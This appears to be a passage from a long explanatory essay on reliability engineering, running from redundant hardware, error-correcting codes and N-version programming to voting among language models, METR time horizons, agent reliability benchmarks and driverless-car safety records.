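Suppose a machine fails at a rate λ and technicians repair it at a rate μ. If it fails every 1,000 hours on average and repairs take two hours, λ is 1/1,000 per hour and μ is 1/2. Now run two such machines, either of which can do the job alone. One or the other fails every 500 hours, a rate of 2λ. The pair stops working only if the second machine fails during the repair of the first, which has a probability of about λ ÷ μ, or 1 in 500. On average the pair therefore goes through about 500 repairs, 500 hours apart, before it fails:

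mean time to failure ≈ (1 ÷ 2λ) × (μ ÷ λ) = μ ÷ 2λ².

The pair fails on average once every 250,000 hours, or 28.5 years, which is 250 times less often than one machine. That is a gain of 2.4 nines for twice the price. Bell used similar arithmetic when it duplicated its telephone processors.

The formula assumes independent failures. Suppose instead that 10% of each machine's faults disable both. Such a fault occurs every 10,000 hours, so the pair lasts only about 10,000 hours, however quickly technicians make repairs. A third machine wouldn't help if the shared faults disabled all three. In this example, shared faults cause most failures of the pair once they exceed 0.4% of all faults.

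| Arrangement | Mean time to failure (hours) | Nines gained over one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1,000 | |
| Two, never repaired | 1,500 | 0.2 |
| Two, but a failure goes unnoticed for 100 hours on average | 6,400 | 0.8 |
| Two, with 10% of faults shared | About 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Two, with independent faults and two-hour repairs | 250,000 | 2.4 |
| The same, with machines that fail a tenth as often | 25 million | 4.4 |

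Most of the gain comes from repair. Without it, the second machine adds only 500 hours. The last row shows that better parts help more in a redundant system. Because the formula squares λ, making each machine fail a tenth as often makes the pair fail a hundredth as often.

### Codes and spares

Computer memory can get much of the benefit of full copies without storing them. The simplest method is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a group even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, so the computer can detect the error but can't identify which bit to correct.

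Richard Hamming of Bell Labs found how to locate the error with overlapping parity checks. His best-known code protects four data bits with three check bits. The seven bits occupy positions 1 to 7, and each position number can be written as a sum using 1, 2 and 4 at most once each. The first check covers every position whose sum includes 1, the second covers those with 2, and the third covers those with 4. If the bit in position 5 flips, the first and third checks fail, and 1 + 4 gives the position to correct.

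Each additional check bit roughly doubles the number of positions the code can cover, so long words need proportionally few check bits. Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, enough to correct any single error and detect any double one. If each bit is independently wrong once in a million reads, an unprotected word is wrong 64 times in a million, while a protected word has two or more errors 2.6 times in a billion. The code therefore adds 4.4 nines for 12.5% more memory. Keeping three full copies and voting on each bit would add another 1.1 nines but need 16 times as much extra memory.

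Here too, shared faults can make the calculation wrong. A broken memory chip can corrupt several bits of the same word, so designers often spread each word across many chips.

Memory makers also put spare rows of cells on each chip. After testing, they permanently redirect the addresses of defective rows to the spares. By the simple yield law, if chips average one defect each, only 37% would work without spares. If each defect damages one row and each chip has four good spares, 99.6% will work. To reach that yield without spares, the factory would have to cut its defect density about 270-fold.

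### Quantum computers

Error correction matters even more in quantum computers, because their units of information, called qubits, are far less reliable than ordinary bits. Engineers spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly run checks that resemble parity checks. The distance of this kind of error-correcting code is the smallest number of errors that can change the information undetected. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors.

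A larger code also has more parts that can fail. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains that increasing the distance reduces logical errors only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Encoding is counterproductive when the rate is above it. Below the threshold, each increase of two in the distance adds one to the number of physical errors that must coincide to cause a logical error, so the logical error rate is divided by a roughly constant factor.

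Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, measured this factor as 2.14, or a third of a nine per step. Their largest code had a distance of 7, used 101 qubits and made an error in 0.143% of correction cycles. If the factor held, reaching one error per million cycles would take ten more steps and about 1,460 qubits. Halving the physical error rate would roughly double the factor, so five steps and about 580 qubits would be enough for the same target.

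Newer hardware gains more from each step. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, reports that errors on Quantinuum's Helios computer fell about 12-fold per step on average, slightly more than one nine. In a press release carried by Thailand Business News, *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, the company announced an error rate of five per million operations, a tenth of its record from the month before. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, says this suggests that useful machines may need far fewer qubits than researchers had thought. Ivezic considers speed the main constraint now. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that larger codes also reduced errors on an IBM processor.

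Quantum codes have a common-cause limit too. When Google ran a simpler code at distances up to 29, rare events that caused correlated errors stopped the error rate from falling further. These events occurred about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles.

### What hardware copies don't fix

Tandem sold business computers with duplicated hardware, so a single broken part seldom stopped the machine. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) found that the main causes of Tandem's outages were software and administration, meaning the people who ran and maintained the system. *NonStop Trends and Wins* (Connect2NonStop, 2025) attributes 18% of the outages to hardware, 25% to software, 14% to the environment, such as power failures, and the largest share to administration. Since hardware caused only 18% of outages, perfect hardware would have added less than 0.1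 of a nine.

*A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) found that by 1990 software caused 62% of reported outages and operators 15%. Software's share could have risen from 25% to 62% without software becoming worse. If software caused as many outages per system as before, total outages per system would have fallen by 60%. Gray did find a clear improvement in hardware and maintenance, though he also thought customers underreported outages caused by operators and the environment.

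Running the same program on two processors can still prevent some software failures. Gray observed that faults in well-tested programs are often transient, because they depend on an unusual coincidence of timing or workload. If a backup process restarts the work from the last consistent state, the coincidence probably won't recur. But a backup can't help if the same fault recurs on it, as happened in the AT&T failure of 1990.

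### Different programs, same mistakes

One remedy is to have different people write each version of the program and let the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more inputs.

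The programs were individually very reliable, but they often failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from their separate failure rates that two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs if the failures were independent. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many.

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01%. But if the failures all fall within a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program has a 50% chance of failing, two programs fail together on 0.5%, or 50 times as often. According to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), small changes in how people write the programs probably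 won't reduce shared failures much.

Some supporters of voting criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only whether failures were independent. Voting can still help when failures overlap, but multiplying the programs' failure rates won't show how much. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for very reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in a million inputs, confirming that they fail together only once in a trillion would take three trillion tests.

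In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle, they used the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

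Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a gain of half a nine. But one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounted for more than half of the original average. Another 500 random tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and would have cost much less than running three programs forever. Voting raised the share of flawless programs only from 56% to 68%.

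### A million steps without an error

Voting worked far better in Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

The system prompted a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong, and repeated the prompt until one move had three more votes than any other.

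The formula for this kind of vote has a short derivation. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, votes are independent, and every wrong answer is the same. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k votes, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ times that of the original. This holds for every such sequence, so

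probability of choosing the right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

If the model is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of one vote leaves one wrong move per thousand, while requiring a lead of three leaves one per billion. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is practically zero with a lead of one, 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. Requiring a three-vote lead therefore adds six nines to the reliability of each move, for about three times as many calls.

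Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

c × s × k ÷ (v × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of a call, s is the number of steps and v is the share of answers the system keeps. The lead needed, k, grows with the logarithm of s, so the cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. At 99.9% accuracy, one more vote of lead is enough for a task 1,000 times as long.

This works only if the steps are small. Asking for 10,000 moves per call would raise the cost more than 10,000-fold, because two answers that long would rarely both be right.

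Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2% of the time. In the Hanoi run, more steps began with two wrong votes than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The right move still won, but a single step where a wrong move was more likely than the right one would probably have ruined the run.

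The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. The prompt supplied a complete strategy, every step had one right answer, and a short conventional program could have solved it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models' ability to carry out a plan but not to make one.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

On harder questions, asking several different models instead of repeatedly asking one may help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when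 they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 130 models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth only 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. The "right" answers were the majority views of 100 people on questions that people often dispute, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

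*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In both studies, voting did no better than the best single model, apart from a negligible gain in one test.

| Task | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model | Nines lost by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
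| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | None |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 0.15 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 0.11 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | 0.22 |

This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because people often don't know in advance which model will be best. In the first set, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so voting was better than choosing one at random.

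Failures also overlap when language models write code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, or 0.12 of a nine, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup would be most useful.

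*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when agents' errors are correlated, enlarging a committee can't reduce its error rate below a certain minimum. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models failed together, so no method that picks one of their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and some of them may have had mistakes in the answer key.

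Choosing models for their differences reduces errors a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen this way with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on five of them the difference was only 0.2 to 1.4 answers per 100.

Voting probably succeeded on the Hanoi puzzle because most of the mistakes were random slips, like Gray's transient faults, so asking again usually gave a different result. On difficult questions, the models more often make the same mistake, and asking again doesn't correct it.

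### Which is the better buy?

Redundancy is cheaper when it cuts failures more than spending the same money on a better part would. If faults are independent and repairs are quick, a second machine cuts failures 250-fold for twice the price, which few better parts can match. If the machines share 10% of their faults, the second one cuts failures only tenfold, so a single machine that fails a tenth as often is the better buy if it costs less than twice as much. Once shared faults cause most of the remaining failures, adding another nine requires removing those faults. For the programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested, five-way voting cut failures by a quarter, so a single model that makes a quarter fewer mistakes is the better buy if it costs less than five times as much.

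Redundancy also requires a way to tell which copy has failed. If the copies are physical parts, the system has to detect a failure before the backup fails too. If they are answers to the same question and the system chooses by vote, a computer has to recognize when two answers agree. That is easy for a move in a puzzle but hard for an essay or a business plan, because two good answers may look very different.

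A reliable check on each answer, such as running a program against good tests, is better than a vote because only one copy needs to be right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions. A perfect checker would therefore have left 1.6% of answers wrong, compared with 15.7% for the vote, a gain of one nine from the same models.

Where no automatic check exists, people can review doubtful cases, as postal keyers do. But reviewing only the cases where models disagree would miss some errors. In Kohli's first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those.

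## How quickly are AI agents gaining reliability, and which of these cases do they resemble?

The best-known measurements of progress in AI agents, from the research nonprofit METR, track the length of tasks agents can complete, not how often they fail. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives agents the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of its attempts.

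As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the agent tries each task six times and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task, and reads the horizons off the curve. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

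*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, put the doubling time at 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The first five rows below come from that update, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

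| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

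The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human task times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

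### From horizons to nines

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and such tasks are hard to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on faulty tasks. If one task in 100 is broken, a perfect agent scores 99%, just as errors in the reference transcript limit a perfect speech recognizer's score. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects the same at higher reliability.

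The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to fill the gap in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This is Lusser's rule with minutes in place of parts. If the 50% horizon is H, the chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/H).

The success rate is 99% when t = H × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99), or about H ÷ 69. On tasks much shorter than H, the failure rate is about 0.69 × t ÷ H, so cutting failures tenfold on a given short task requires a horizon ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings.

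The model also predicts that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that on METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio is 5.5, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply. On the kind of curve METR fits, that ratio means a tenfold cut in failures takes 4.1 doublings of the horizon.

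| Period | Doubling time | Years per nine, constant failure rate | Years per nine, with GPT-5's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons hasn't stayed the same. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which it later revised, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a 14-fold gap. GPT-4's 80% horizon was about 37 seconds. Extending the Opus curve down to 37-second tasks gives a failure rate of about 2%, compared with GPT-4's 20%, which is a gain of one nine in three years.

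The estimated 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 13 minutes assuming a constant failure rate, but nine seconds using METR's type of curve. The nine-second figure is hard to believe, since the same method gives about 29 seconds for the older GPT-5, but it shows why METR is right not to publish a 99% horizon.

Direct evidence also counts against a constant failure rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's results for 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for an AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. With a constant failure rate, agents should have failed the longer tasks many times as often. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Agents' early progress was therefore less impressive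 than the chart suggests, and their progress since early 2025 has been more impressive.

One to three years per nine therefore seems a reasonable pace for short software tasks that a program can check. But nobody has measured an agent gaining two or three nines in succession.

People don't reach 99% on METR's tasks either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the agents with METR's human testers. The testers' success also fell as tasks got longer, to an estimated 22% at 16 hours, and GPT-5 was more reliable than they were on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. METR gives this comparison little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish the long tasks.

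### Can accuracy rise without reliability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 research questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Newer models were much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

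The score averages measures of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is how much accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. The average excludes a fourth group of measures, on the harm that agents do, so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.

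These measures are designed to leave out how often the agent succeeds. For one part of consistency, a task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent solves it. A task the agent always solves or never solves scores 1, while a task it solves in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

Suppose an agent always solves four tasks out of ten, never solves another four, and solves each of the last two in three runs out of five. Its successor always solves seven, never solves one, and still solves each of the last two in three runs out of five. The failure rate drops from 48% to 18%, a gain of 0.4 of a nine, but consistency stays at 0.81. Both findings can therefore be true. Agents fail less often, as METR's data show, but it is nearly as hard as before to predict when they might fail.

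METR saw the same mixture in GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded only sometimes at the rest, so retrying helps only with that last group.

Rabanser and colleagues' tests were too small to track how many nines of reliability agents have gained. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. They ran each task five times, and by the rule of three, a perfect score on all 130 runs would establish only that the success rate was at least 97.7%, or 1.6 nines. They also used a single software setup for each set of tasks, and a different setup might have made the agents more consistent.

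### Harder work

On harder work, agents haven't gained their first nine. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, a gain of 0.2 of a nine.

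How soon agents would reach 90% depends on how we extend the trend. If the failure rate keeps falling by the same percentage each year, they would take another three and a half years. If the odds of failure (the ratio of failures to successes) keep falling at the rate that produced their 27-fold drop, they would take about ten months. Extrapolating from the odds can give too early a date, though. In 1997 postal machines went from reading 2% of handwritten addresses to reading 23%. The same calculation at the end of that year would have put 90% about a year away, but reaching it took about nine years.

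When OpenAI's researchers give agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete 46% of them, according to company figures cited in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depend heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

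*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such figures with extrapolations of METR's chart. The best agents should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, according to one extrapolation. Naam's ratios implied an 80% horizon for real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google when he compared the same models instead of the best available.

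Some of that gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents, an objection Naam considers. If 15% of the jobs researchers give agents are impossible as described, a perfect agent would succeed at only 85%, and even a very good one would have a short 80% horizon. Naam's extrapolated figures also rest on a general index of model ability rather than direct tests. But METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

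*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress continued exponentially on tasks that a program can check. The models' judgment lagged. When AI models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, although the best designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

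### Driverless cars

Among systems with a long public record, driverless cars are the most similar to AI agents. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and the project, now a company called Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

Waymo's reports to California's motor vehicle department give a rough pace of improvement. Test drivers took over from the software once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 29,945 miles in 2020. That is 24 times less often, or one nine every 3.6 years, which is slower than the 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine that Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies. In 2021, when Waymo did nearly four times as much testing in the state, the figure fell to about 8,000 miles, a loss of 0.6 of a nine. These counts are a poor measure of safety because companies decide for themselves which takeovers to report, and the rate depends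 on where they test.

Crashes are a better measure. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the company's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, which is 0.8 of a nine. There were few such crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%, or 0.2 to 2 nines.

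The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo's own staff made it, the cars drove in places with mild weather and mostly stayed off freeways, and the human rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes. It also doesn't measure how quickly Waymo improved.

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. By September 2025, 16 years after the project began, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver.

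### Which earlier cases are closest?

Developers can repair agents faster than engineers could repair any other system described here, except other software. A new version can reach every user in a day, whereas fly-by-wire airliners made only 59% of jet flights 37 years after their introduction. But a developer can't find and replace the faulty part of a neural network the way a technician could replace a circuit board in a telephone exchange. The usual fix is more training, which can make the model worse at other tasks. For example, retraining Whisper on Malay ruined its performance in other languages.

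Wide use produces many failures to learn from. If agents followed Duane's law with an exponent of 0.5, they would gain a nine every two years with cumulative use growing tenfold a year, or every 4.2 years if it tripled each year. However, developers learn only from failures that someone notices. A crash is obvious, but a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for months. This is one reason agents have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

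AI companies also replace the whole model every few months. Chip makers face a similar reset when they introduce a new process, because yields start low again each time. New AI models are usually better on average than the ones they replace, so AI companies lose less with each change than chip makers do. A new model can still be worse in particular ways, and Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

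All copies of a model share its faults, much as AT&T's switches shared the program that failed in 1990. Voting among different models removes only some of these faults. A common cause can also make human backup fail, as happened with Waymo's cars in December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow and some cars blocked the streets.

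Agents differ most from telephone switches and reactors in the variety of their work. A switch had one job, and Bell could test how it responded to faults by inserting 50,000 of them. People give agents new kinds of work as soon as the old kinds become easy. Speech recognition similarly lost about a nine when researchers moved from read sentences to telephone calls. If users keep choosing harder tasks, the failure rate per task may hardly change even while agents gain nines on any fixed set of tasks.

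Many agents can hand tasks over to a person, as postal machines sent illegible envelopes to keyers. That works well only if the agent hands over the right tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better than older ones at estimating their average success rate. But on GAIA, recent models were no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. A postal machine with that weakness would have sent keyers many envelopes it had read correctly and misdirected many others it had misread.

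Postal address readers are probably the closest precedent for AI agents doing office work, because they too failed at nearly everything at first, and people did what they couldn't. Driverless cars are a closer precedent for agents that act without review, because in both cases a mistake causes damage before anyone can correct it.

### Faster or slower than the precedents?

The strongest reason to expect faster progress than airliners made is that AI now helps to improve AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. If so, a nine that would have taken two years might take one, at least where research is the bottleneck. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR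 says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. People also still choose the research questions and judge the results, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says of its own laboratory.

The software around agents can also make them more reliable. A program can run tests on an agent's code, undo a bad change, or require a person's approval before a payment. Measures like these remove whole classes of failure, as gas hoses that fit only the right supply did in anesthesia. Developers can add them without waiting for a better model.

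The main reason to expect slower progress is that the fast pace comes from tasks with clear answers, and from the first one or two nines. Duane's law, IBM's rare software faults and the postal plateau all suggest that later failures will be more varied and harder to find. Training against an automatic check can't remove a failure that the check doesn't detect.

Showing that an agent is reliable may also take longer than making it reliable. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, that is 5,000 hours of work. Showing the next nine would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 25 people, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.
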